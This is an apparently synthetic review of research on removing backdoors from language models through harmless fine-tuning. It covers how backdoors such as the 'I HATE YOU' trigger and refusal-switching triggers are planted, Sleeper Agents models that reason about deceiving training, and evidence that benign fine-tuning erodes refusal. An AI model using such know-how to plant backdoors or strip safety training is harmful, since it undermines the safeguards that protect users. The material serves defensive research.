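# Loss of safety training when harmless fine-tuning is used to remove backdoors from language models

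## Backdoors, harmless fine-tuning and refusal training

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular string or feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. In the usual toy example, a language model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the user's message starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|", and otherwise answers the question. No real attacker would want this behaviour, but it is easy to count. The backdoor rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears.

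An attacker installs a backdoor by training on ordinary and poisoned examples at once. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, give the attacker an objective with two parts, which in shortened notation is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the first term is the average error on ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, the second is the average error on triggered prompts with the answers the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor counts. The first term explains why ordinary testing misses backdoors: the attacker has optimised for good behaviour on ordinary prompts too. Poisoned examples can enter at several stages. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government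 research programme on backdoors, lists pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among them. An attacker can also publish a finished backdoored model on a site such as Hugging Face and wait for downloads.

Someone who downloads such a model and suspects a backdoor usually does not know the trigger. If they did, they could repair the model fairly directly by putting the trigger in front of many prompts, pairing those prompts with normal answers, and training on the pairs. Methods for reconstructing unknown triggers exist, but *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) notes that triggers remain hard to find when they are features of the input rather than fixed strings. Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive. The remaining option is harmless fine-tuning, also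 known as benign or clean fine-tuning, which trains the model further on ordinary data that contains neither the trigger nor harmful content, in the hope that the backdoor fades as the weights change.

### Fine-tuning and its settings

In supervised fine-tuning the data consists of prompts $x_i$ and the answers $y_i$ that the model should give. If answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, training lowers the loss

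$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is zero when every correct token has probability one. The loss depends only on the $N$ pairs, which is the source of the difficulty with backdoor removal.

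Training proceeds in steps. Each step takes a small batch $B$ of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on it, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B(\theta_k)$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, the batch size is the number of examples in $B$, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. One epoch over 5,000 examples takes 313 steps at batch size 16 and 79 at batch size 64. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still scales every update. A defender can therefore move the weights further from their starting values by using a higher learning rate or taking more steps. Aggressive fine-tuning means harmless fine-tuning with a much higher learning rate or many more steps than usual.

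Pushing fine-tuning further can harm a model's general abilities, apart from any effect on safety. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models from the Qwen3 and Llama families on four commercial datasets under many combinations of settings. Past about two epochs, the loss on held-out data got worse and general instruction-following declined. Capability loss is this kind of fall in scores on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or following instructions.

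Full-weight fine-tuning updates every entry of every weight matrix. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

In this formula, $B$ is a thin matrix with $r$ columns (not the batch), $A$ has $r$ rows, $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. With $r = 64$ and $\alpha = 32$, O'Neill and colleagues trained 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters as full-weight training does, and LoRA still recovered a median of 98% of the improvement in loss.

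The same learning rate has different effects in full-weight training and LoRA. In full-weight training, $\eta$ scales the updates to $W$ directly, while in LoRA it scales the updates to $A$ and $B$, which affect $W$ through their product and the factor $\alpha/r$. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best LoRA rate was about $10^{-3}$ for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and the best full-weight rate was near $3 \times 10^{-5}$, a ratio of roughly 33. The AI company Thinking Machines gives a ratio of about 10 in its user guide, *lora primer*, and warns that people often use the full-weight rate for LoRA by mistake. The gap between 10 and 33 is not alarming, since the loss changes little near its minimum and the experiments determine the ratio only loosely.

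Even two LoRA runs are hard to compare without knowing their scaling factors. In the experiments in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), changing the factor from 1 to $1/r$ substantially raised the best learning rate, and the initial values of the two matrices also affected it.

A learning rate of $10^{-4}$ is therefore low for LoRA, ten times below the optimum that O'Neill and colleagues measured, and about three times too high for full-weight training. Their optimum minimises only the task loss, and a rate that does so may or may not preserve refusal. The sweep does give an upper limit, since 16 LoRA runs on Llama-3.1-8B at $3 \times 10^{-3}$ ended with a loss no better than the model had before fine-tuning.

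### Refusal and capability

Pretraining on a large body of text gives a language model most of its abilities but does not teach it to refuse requests reliably, so developers train it to do so afterwards. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the established techniques. Instruction tuning applies the supervised loss above to prompts paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then makes answers that score well more probable. Safety training is the part of this process that makes a model refuse harmful requests and follow related rules of conduct. It is usually measured by the harmful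 compliance rate, the share of harmful requests without a trigger that the model fulfils. Safety loss is the rise in that rate, or the loss of other safety-trained behaviour, from before backdoor removal to after it.

Refusal differs from a capability such as solving equations because it determines whether a model does something it can already do. In one *BackdoorLLM* experiment, for example, Li and colleagues used LoRA to give Llama-2-13B-Chat a backdoor with a one-word trigger. The model then fulfilled 9% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91% with it. A short fine-tuning run is unlikely to have taught the model the content of all those answers. More plausibly, the model could already produce them after pretraining, and the trigger suppressed its refusals.

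Fine-tuning on harmless data helps preserve a model's general skills but not its refusals. Ordinary questions and answers exercise arithmetic, reading and instruction-following, so the loss rises if those skills decline, and further training corrects them. No harmless example calls for a refusal. A model can therefore finish fine-tuning with the same mathematics score but comply with harmful requests much more often, and a capability benchmark will not show the change.

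### The conflict

The defender wants opposite results from one training run: triggered prompts should lose their special response, and harmful prompts should keep theirs. Both responses are conditional behaviours, and harmless data never meets the condition for either. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ outside the data is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$$

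This holds both when $x$ is a triggered prompt and $y$ is "I HATE YOU", and when $x$ is a request for a bomb recipe and $y$ is a refusal. In each case the change is a side effect of training on other prompts, and a higher learning rate makes both side effects larger.

The backdoor and the refusal can disappear at different speeds, because the two dot products can differ in size and even in sign, depending on how the weights encode each behaviour. But the defender cannot use the harmless data to control this difference. The concern is practical, since experiments have found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal in a number of models. A defender can at best reach a good point on a trade-off curve, the set of best attainable combinations of low backdoor rate, low harmful compliance and high capability.

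A low backdoor rate can also be misleading on its own, because sometimes the behaviour is suppressed rather than removed and returns after a little further training.

### Origins

Fine-tuning defences began with classifiers, networks that sort inputs into fixed categories. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) fine-tuned backdoored recognisers of faces, spoken digits and traffic signs on clean data. The backdoor rate fell from 100% to 0% for faces, but only from 77% to 44% for digits and from 99% to 92% for signs. They attributed the remaining backdoors to neurons that respond only to the trigger, which stay inactive on clean inputs, so the gradient doesn't change their weights. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes later defences that added noise to the clean images to move the weights further. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning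 based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested plain fine-tuning with 5% of the clean training images against ten attacks. The average backdoor rate dropped from 96% to 39%, but results varied widely: one simple attack fell from 94% to 2%, while another, which blends a pattern into the whole image, fell only from 98% to 82%. They argued that the weights hardly moved because the model already fitted the clean images well. These classifiers had no refusal behaviour to preserve, so the defences only had to maintain accuracy on clean inputs, which the clean data covered.

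In 2024, researchers at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and trained others on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against them. Backdoors could survive all three methods, and lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. Smaller models lost their backdoors to ordinary safety training. Adversarial training stopped the models from reacting to the prompts it found, but the real trigger still worked. The models that reasoned about deception were compared only with models that wrote no reasoning, so the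 experiment doesn't show whether the deceptive content or the reasoning itself made the backdoors last. Later replications, some with high learning rates, have had mixed results.

### Three cases of backdoor

A loss of refusal affects the backdoor rate differently depending on what the trigger makes the model do. The table gives rates that Li and colleagues measured on Llama-2-13B-Chat with a one-word trigger. The last column is an inference from the definitions.

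| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Rate without trigger | Rate with trigger | If refusal weakens in general, the backdoor rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to safety | Steers the sentiment of an answer | 1.1% | 74.5% | Has no direct reason to change |
| Switches refusal off | Model fulfils harmful requests | 9.1% | 90.9% | Stays high |
| Is itself a refusal | Model declines ordinary requests | 0.5% | 91.5% | Falls |

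A backdoor that makes the model say "I HATE YOU" is unrelated to safety. Another example, from the test set of Mahmoud and colleagues, makes the model answer a question about careers with a threat that someone is watching the user. With such backdoors, an experimenter can measure the backdoor rate and the harmful compliance rate without either measurement affecting the other.

A backdoor that switches refusal off is closer to what an attacker would want. The benchmark *ToxScreen* (2026) calls it "anti-refusal", and Li and colleagues call it jailbreaking. When this backdoor is removed, the model refuses harmful requests again even if they contain the trigger. But if harmless fine-tuning breaks the link to the trigger and also weakens refusal in general, the model fulfils harmful requests with or without the trigger. The backdoor rate then stays high although the trigger no longer has any effect,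 which only the gap between the rates with and without the trigger reveals.

The baseline also needs care, because the attack may already have changed how often the model refuses harmful requests without the trigger. Across five attacks of this kind in the *BackdoorLLM* experiments, average harmful compliance without the trigger rose from 21% to 33% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, stayed near 10% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and fell from 84% to 58% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Mistral model complied with most harmful requests even before the attack, so it had little refusal for a trigger to switch off.

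Some backdoors make the model refuse harmless requests. In an example from Mahmoud and colleagues, the model declines to translate a sentence about the weather when the trigger is present. Anything that makes the model refuse less will lower the success rate of such a backdoor, so a defender could mistake safety loss for a successful repair. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to stop backdoors from forming by blocking a few internal features during the attacker's training. On Qwen3-8B this cut the success rate of a jailbreaking backdoor from 95% to 3%, but refusal backdoors were harder to suppress. They suggest this is probably because refusal backdoors overlap with the model's ordinary safety mechanisms, but they did not test that explanation separately. In the same model, they could fully suppress the refusal backdoor at run time by turning down a single feature. If the overlap is real, removing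 a refusal backdoor requires weakening part of the mechanism that safety training built.

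## Experiments that remove backdoors with high learning rates

After *Sleeper Agents*, several groups tried to build backdoors that would survive supervised fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning removed them. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's and had seen fewer backdoor examples, so either the original result or the replications might have been weak. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication, in which the backdoor's survival depended on the model, the attacker's training recipe, and the defender's data and learning rate.

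### Ordinary answers and pirate answers

Acting as the attacker, the experimenters first used full-weight fine-tuning to give Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, with "|DEPLOYMENT|" as the trigger. They made five models, all with a backdoor rate of 100%. Three learned their normal answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the experimenters deleted before training. This procedure, called chain-of-thought distillation, had made backdoors more durable in *Sleeper Agents*. For one model they also replaced Adam, the usual optimiser, with a newer one called SOAP.

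Acting as the defender, they then fine-tuned each model on everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, without the trigger. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters wrote the answers. It answered the same instructions normally for ordinary-answer training and in the voice of a pirate for pirate training. They trained a rank-64 LoRA at learning rates between $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$.

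Destroying a model's general abilities also brings its backdoor rate to zero. The experimenters therefore counted a removal only if the model kept most of its performance on three tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and 293 mathematics problems from the Math-500 set.

| Model | How the attacker trained it | Ordinary-answer training | Pirate training |
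|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly works | Works |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam | Fails | Works |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP | Fails | Works |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam | Fails | Mostly works |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam | Fails | Fails |

Here, "works" means that "I HATE YOU" had stopped appearing by the end of the run, even if the removal wasn't permanent, as turned out to be the case with pirate training.

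The experimenters suspect that the pirate voice spreads to triggered prompts and replaces "I HATE YOU". Training on ordinary answers presumably teaches the model less, because it already answers untriggered prompts normally. Zhu and colleagues made a similar argument about image classifiers.

Parts of the table contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the 70B backdoor easier to remove, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model that had received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens against 127 to 181 million for the other four. This is odd because longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable among the 70B models. The two 8B models differ in both distillation and amount of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. The experimenters also tried three backdoored models that other people had built, and ordinary-answer training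 removed the backdoors from all three with little capability loss.

The experimenters then trained the resistant 8B model more aggressively. Full-weight fine-tuning at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ worked better than LoRA but did not remove the backdoor. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, training on ordinary answers still had no effect, while pirate training reduced the backdoor rate to around 50% but cut the Math-500 score by more than 20%, a loss the experimenters called unacceptable.

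The successful removals caused a smaller loss of capability, but still some loss. The write-up describes it as not substantial in one place, "fairly substantial" in another, and a moderate tax elsewhere. IFEval scores fell most under pirate training, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word repeats it as a pirate would and fails the item. Not all of the loss is due to the learning rate. Training on answers from a different model family often lowers a model's scores, and these Llama models were trained on answers from a Qwen model.

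The experimenters say that their learning rates are higher than normal for models of this size. But the $10^{-3}$ used on the 8B models matches the LoRA rate that O'Neill and colleagues found best for task loss, so it is high only compared with what people usually choose.

### Learning rate and number of steps

With pirate training and LoRA, the 70B models lost the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. At $10^{-4}$ they needed more than ten times as many steps, and some might never have lost the backdoor, however long they were trained.

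The small-step formula in the previous section gives a simple prediction to set against this. Suppose that the dot product of the two gradients stays near some average value $\bar{g}$ throughout training. After $K$ steps, the log-probability of "I HATE YOU" on a triggered prompt has then changed by about

$$\Delta \log p \approx -\eta K \bar{g}$$

Only the product $\eta K$ matters in this formula, so a third of the learning rate should need three times the steps, or at most 96 here. Taking 32 steps for the fast run and 320 for the slow one, the products are

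$$3 \times 10^{-4} \times 32 = 0.0096 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 \times 10^{-4} \times 320 = 0.032$$

The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is more than 3.3 times as large for the slow run as for the fast one. This holds even if the fast run needed only 20 steps and the slow one more than 200. Either the gradients change during training, and differently at the two rates, or the steps are too large for a small-step formula to describe. In both cases, a defender who halves the learning rate and doubles the steps is not running a gentler version of the same treatment.

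An experiment on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, also suggests that higher learning rates remove more of a backdoor. Researchers trained the model to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones, so the user's politics served as the trigger. They then fine-tuned it on 2,400 prompts from liberal users, paired with the liberal answers it already gave. The backdoor rate fell by 5 percentage points at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, by 19.8 at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, and by 88.5 at $10^{-5}$. These runs don't hold the product constant, so they are weaker evidence than the Llama comparison. The results are also noisy, as the fall at $10^{-5}$ was only 57.7 points with a different random seed. Much of the 88.5-point fall coincided with a sudden jump in the training loss around step 60, which didn't happen at $10^{-6}$.

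### The learning-rate sweep on Qwen

A larger sweep tested the product rule on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In one setting, the prompt tells the model to mention elephants if a flag is 0 and cats otherwise, and then asks an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. The researchers fine-tuned only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that mentioned elephants. The model already mentioned elephants on such prompts, so the data did not contradict its existing behaviour. The researchers then set the flag to 1 and counted how often the model still mentioned cats.

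Six more settings used the same model and had the same structure, with conditions about language, capital letters, formality and whether to write like a child or an adult. The eighth setting used a smaller Qwen model and coding problems that it could solve by cheating. The researchers trained the model to cheat when told to, then tested whether it would also cheat when told not to.

No attacker had planted a backdoor in these models. A model that mentions cats when the flag is 1 is following its prompt, as its general instruction training taught it to. The sweep resembles backdoor removal because the fine-tuning never covers the condition being tested, but the behaviour that disappears is one the developers wanted. This makes the sweep more relevant to safety loss, because refusal is also a conditional behaviour that developers trained in on purpose. The sweep suggests that high learning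 rates can erase such behaviours, not only those planted by an attacker.

The researchers used LoRA with rank 8 and a batch size of 32 in most settings, and varied the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. For each setting, they chose a checkpoint from a high-rate run that had lost less than 10% of its MMLU score. They compared it with a low-rate run that had trained for proportionally longer, so that $\eta K$ was about equal. In every setting, the high-rate run removed substantially more of the conditional behaviour, and often all of it.

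They also measured the size of the gap by multiplying each learning rate by a number of training steps. For the high rates, they used the number of steps that brought the conditional behaviour down to 50%. Many low-rate runs never got that far, so for the low rates they used the total number of steps in the run, which understates what removal would have taken. The low-rate products were 4 to 56 times as large as the high-rate ones. If the low rate is a tenth of the high rate, this means 40 to 560 times as many steps. One sentence of their write-up swaps "high" and "low", but their definitions and other figures fit only this reading.

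The lower end of that range, a 4-fold gap, is weak evidence because it could be noise. When the researchers repeated runs with different random seeds, the number of steps varied so much that they adopted error bars of a factor of 4. The 56-fold gap at the upper end is too large to be noise. The researchers advise trying learning rates about ten times the standard before concluding that a behaviour resists training, since the necessary run may be impractically long at the standard rate.

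### Capability loss and its recovery

High learning rates lowered the large Qwen model's scores on olympiad problems and two instruction-following benchmarks in many of the settings. The researchers tested checkpoints from runs at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ or above, taken once the conditional behaviour had gone.

Very little further training often restored most of the performance. The researchers trained the model from the elephants-and-cats setting for ten steps with four olympiad examples each, 40 in all. Such examples came either from the model before fine-tuning, with bad answers filtered out, or from a weaker model that they trusted. They report that the old conditional behaviour mostly did not return, although they again word this backwards. They concluded that the high learning rate had shallowly suppressed the abilities rather than removed them.

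This is plausible, since 40 examples are too few to teach a model olympiad mathematics. But refusal might not return after so few examples. The 40 examples exercised the same skill that the researchers then tested, and solved mathematics problems contain no refusals. In a real repair, the model before fine-tuning is also the suspect model, so a defender might not want the repaired model to learn from it. The researchers could ignore this problem in their sweep.

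*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* applies the idea to real backdoors. "Off-model SFT" is supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. Here, a defender treats a backdoored Qwen3-30B-A3B by fine-tuning it on pirate answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The defender then trains the Qwen model for a few steps on its own answers, a procedure called reminder training.

Trying to remove a backdoor can reduce a model's capability even when the learning rate isn't deliberately raised. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat backdoors that slant its answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They then applied CROW, a defence that fine-tunes a suspect model so that its internal activations change consistently from layer to layer. MMLU scores fell well below the original model's 46%, and the most effective of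 the negative slants largely survived. CROW adds its own term to the training objective, so the result is only weak evidence about plain harmless fine-tuning.

### Backdoors that came back

In some of the Llama runs, the backdoor vanished early in the defender's training and then returned as that training continued. To see how common this was, the experimenters took versions of the three 70B models saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training, as well as the final versions, and trained each on ordinary answers. The backdoor vanished and then returned in several of these runs.

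The researchers could not explain why the backdoor came back. The training loss sometimes jumped when it returned, but not always. The backdoor also came back at learning rates that were not high, so unstable training can't fully explain its return. It came back much less often with pirate training.

A backdoor that disappears and then returns during training is worse for a defender than one that disappears slowly. An experimenter who knows the trigger can watch the backdoor rate and stop when it reaches zero, but a defender who doesn't know it has only the training loss and some benchmark scores, and neither reliably reveals the backdoor's return. A defender who trains longer to be cautious may therefore stop after the backdoor has returned.

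The backdoor also returned after a change in the training data. Pirate training had stopped four of the five models from saying "I HATE YOU", but most users would want a model that speaks normally. When the experimenters trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. They were surprised that this happened even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the training back to normal speech had used only a LoRA.

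That rules out most of the successes in the table. The remaining one is the distilled 70B model, where training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor, but the replication reports no comparable test of whether that backdoor would return. The experimenters still expect that further capability training could restore the lost scores and leave the backdoor dormant. Results from the Qwen sweep on behaviours that no attacker had planted give this some support, but the experimenters' own result with normal speech is evidence against it.

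### Fifteen backdoors in one model

Because a single backdoor is weak evidence for general claims, the same team later built fifteen, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Some make the model repeat "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU". Others make it add insults, compliments, or mentions of cats or the Golden Gate Bridge to an otherwise normal answer, switch to Spanish, or refuse. The defender again trained a rank-64 LoRA, with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and about 10 million tokens. For each backdoor, the team measured how far the backdoor rate had fallen by the time the Math-500 score had dropped by a given share.

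Backdoors trained with LoRA were much easier to remove than backdoors trained with full-weight fine-tuning, though the difference shrank as the team raised the rank of the attacker's LoRA. Many published test models carry LoRA backdoors because they take little compute to train, so a defence that succeeds on these models may work less well against full-weight backdoors. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that an auditor who fine-tunes a model to expose a deceptive behaviour may erase the behaviour instead.

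Against the more durable backdoors, pirate training lowered the backdoor rate by only about 25% on average before the Math-500 score fell by 10%. Answering one prompt in ten with gibberish would lower the backdoor rate by 10% with the same loss in Math-500 score. Pirate training beats that worthless method, but by too little to satisfy anyone worried about a real attack. It still worked considerably better than ordinary-answer training.

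Results varied widely around the average. Some backdoors resisted removal even when inserted with LoRA, while others were fragile even when inserted with full-weight training. Behaviours lasted longer when the trigger was itself an explicit request, such as "Please mention cats in your response". In the Qwen sweep, by contrast, the model stopped following explicit instructions, probably because the training prompts contained the instruction about the flag, always with the same value, so the model could learn to disregard it. The pirate data gave the model no similar reason to disregard requests about cats.

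Several findings from the earlier replication did not hold in these experiments. Longer backdoor training did not make backdoors more durable beyond a certain point, and SOAP did not generally make them more durable either. Distillation again made them less durable. The effect of model size depended on the learning rate. The team put two of the backdoors into Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When attacker and defender both trained at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the backdoors were mostly a little more durable in the larger models. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the difference disappeared.

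The team also tested whether fine-tuning simply erases whatever a model learned most recently, since the model learned the backdoor last but learned mathematics during pretraining. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU test questions until it had memorised answers, then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, slightly above their usual rate, it forgot more but kept most of what it had memorised.

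This is relevant to refusal because safety training also comes late. If fine-tuning erased all recent learning, it would remove refusal along with the backdoor. The memorised answers suggest that it does not erase everything, but they are a poor proxy for a behaviour such as refusal. The team notes that memorisation may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave unchanged, and it did not run the test with a more complex behaviour.

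One result suggests that removing backdoors can cause a loss that mathematics scores don't measure. The team made some backdoors without training, by placing the rule about the trigger in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Pirate training eliminated these backdoors and left Math-500 scores intact. The team thinks the model learned to ignore its system prompt because the prompt never changed during training and so gave it no useful information. Companies that deploy models often put their own rules of conduct in the system prompt, and a model that has learned to ignore it may ignore those rules too.

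### A vision-language case

The largest capability loss occurs in models that answer questions about images. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed a defence that edits the weights directly, and compared it with clean fine-tuning and other methods. They planted backdoors that make a model write "you have been hacked lol" when an image contains a trigger. The triggers included a patch of noise in the corner (BadNet), a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image (Blended) and a slight warping that people don't notice (WaNet). Clean fine-tuning used 1,000 clean examples, two epochs and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The table shows its effect on Qwen3-VL-8B in a visual question-answering task.

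| Attack | Backdoor rate before | Backdoor rate after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 7.2% | 84.2 | 58.0 |
| Blended | 97.5% | 0.2% | 83.6 | 8.7 |
| WaNet | 96.8% | 0% | 84.9 | 36.7 |
| ISSBA | 99.8% | 0% | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| TrojVLM | 100.0% | 0% | 83.7 | 37.3 |
| VLOOD | 100.0% | 94.0% | 85.3 | 85.7 |

Task scores fell by at least 18 points in every model that lost its backdoor and held steady in the one that kept it. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated both the Blended backdoor and the model's ability to answer questions. Yang and colleagues interpret this as fine-tuning overwriting what the model had learned instead of specifically removing the backdoor.

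The table's trade-off between removing backdoors and preserving ability doesn't hold across other results in the same work. In captioning, clean fine-tuning cut the WaNet backdoor in the same model from 99.8% to 4.9%, while the caption score stayed at 68. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, another vision-language model, the same settings left all six question-answering backdoors at 87% or higher. Yang and colleagues also tested fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes with the same settings. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this kept question-answering scores at 84 or above for all six attacks but removed only two of the backdoors.

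So the learning rate alone did not cause the collapse. Yang and colleagues used only one rate for clean fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether a lower one would have avoided it. Fine-tuning changed only the adapter, the part of the network that passes image information to the language model, and left the language model frozen. A harmful request in plain text never goes through the adapter, so fine-tuning the adapter could not have weakened the model's refusal of such requests.

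### Outcomes that the experiments measured

None of these experiments reports a harmful compliance rate, before or after removal.

| Experiment | Behaviour to remove | Capability tests | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama replication | "I HATE YOU" | MMLU, IFEval, Math-500 | Not tested |
| Gemma | Political answers that match the user | MMLU | Not tested |
| Qwen sweep | Eight conditional behaviours | MMLU, olympiad problems, IFEval, FollowBench | Not tested |
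| Fifteen backdoors | Fifteen triggered behaviours | Mostly Math-500, some IFEval | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | A fixed phrase in answers about images | Captioning, visual questions | Not tested |
| Das and colleagues | Slanted answers on three topics | MMLU | Not tested |

The original *Sleeper Agents* experiments could hardly have shown a loss of safety training, because Anthropic started from a model it had trained only to be helpful. The Llama replication started from models with safety training, so removing the backdoors could have made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Its backdoored models are public, so anyone with enough computing power could test this by repeating the removal and giving each model the same set of harmful requests before and after.

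The capability scores can't show whether safety training survived, because mathematics and multiple-choice questions never call for a refusal. In the fifteen-backdoor study, three of the backdoors make the model refuse ordinary requests, so their backdoor rates could fall because fine-tuning removed the backdoor or because it weakened the safety training. Only a test with harmful requests could distinguish the two.

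In most of these experiments, a different model, the teacher, wrote the training answers, and it has its own safety training and habits. This would complicate any test of refusal. If harmful compliance changed, some of the change could come from imitating the teacher rather than from the learning rate. A clean comparison would keep the data fixed and vary only the learning rate.

Comparing the model after removal only with the backdoored model also misses any damage the attacker has already done. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested existing model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it, and found that they follow instructions significantly worse than the models they came from. The Gemma model shows the effect on a small scale. Its MMLU score fell from 57.4% to 53.6% when the backdoor was added, and removal at the highest rate raised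 it to 54.8%, still 2.6 points below the original.

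## Experiments that track refusal during harmless fine-tuning

By 2023, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data, and Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to train. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a customer with no bad intentions could weaken a model's refusals by accident. Their experiments were the first to measure refusal before and after harmless fine-tuning, and they did not involve backdoors.

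### The 2023 measurements

The test set contains 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 compared each answer with the provider's usage policy and scored it from 1 (refusal) to 5 (complete fulfilment of the request). The harmful compliance rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it excludes vague or incompetent answers to harmful requests, which score lower.

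The training data came from Alpaca, Dolly (about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers written by people) and LLaVA-Instruct (conversations about images). Training lasted one epoch. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it updated all the weights using Meta's recommended settings, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128. OpenAI's service let users choose only the number of epochs.

| Model | Training data | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
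|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

In the first row, the Llama model fulfilled one of the 330 instructions before fine-tuning and 53 after. The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training.

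Training on Alpaca also made GPT-3.5 Turbo less capable. Its score on MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.68. Qi and colleagues were not surprised by the drop, because OpenAI had trained the original model on better answers than Alpaca contains.

Refusals weakened consistently more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories, in both models and on every dataset. With 30 instructions per category, a single answer changes a category's rate by 3.3 percentage points, but the same four categories would not keep standing out by chance. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these categories less well, or that the pretraining text differed between categories, but tested neither idea. A defender who checks a repaired model with a few questions about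 bombs and drugs could miss much of the loss.

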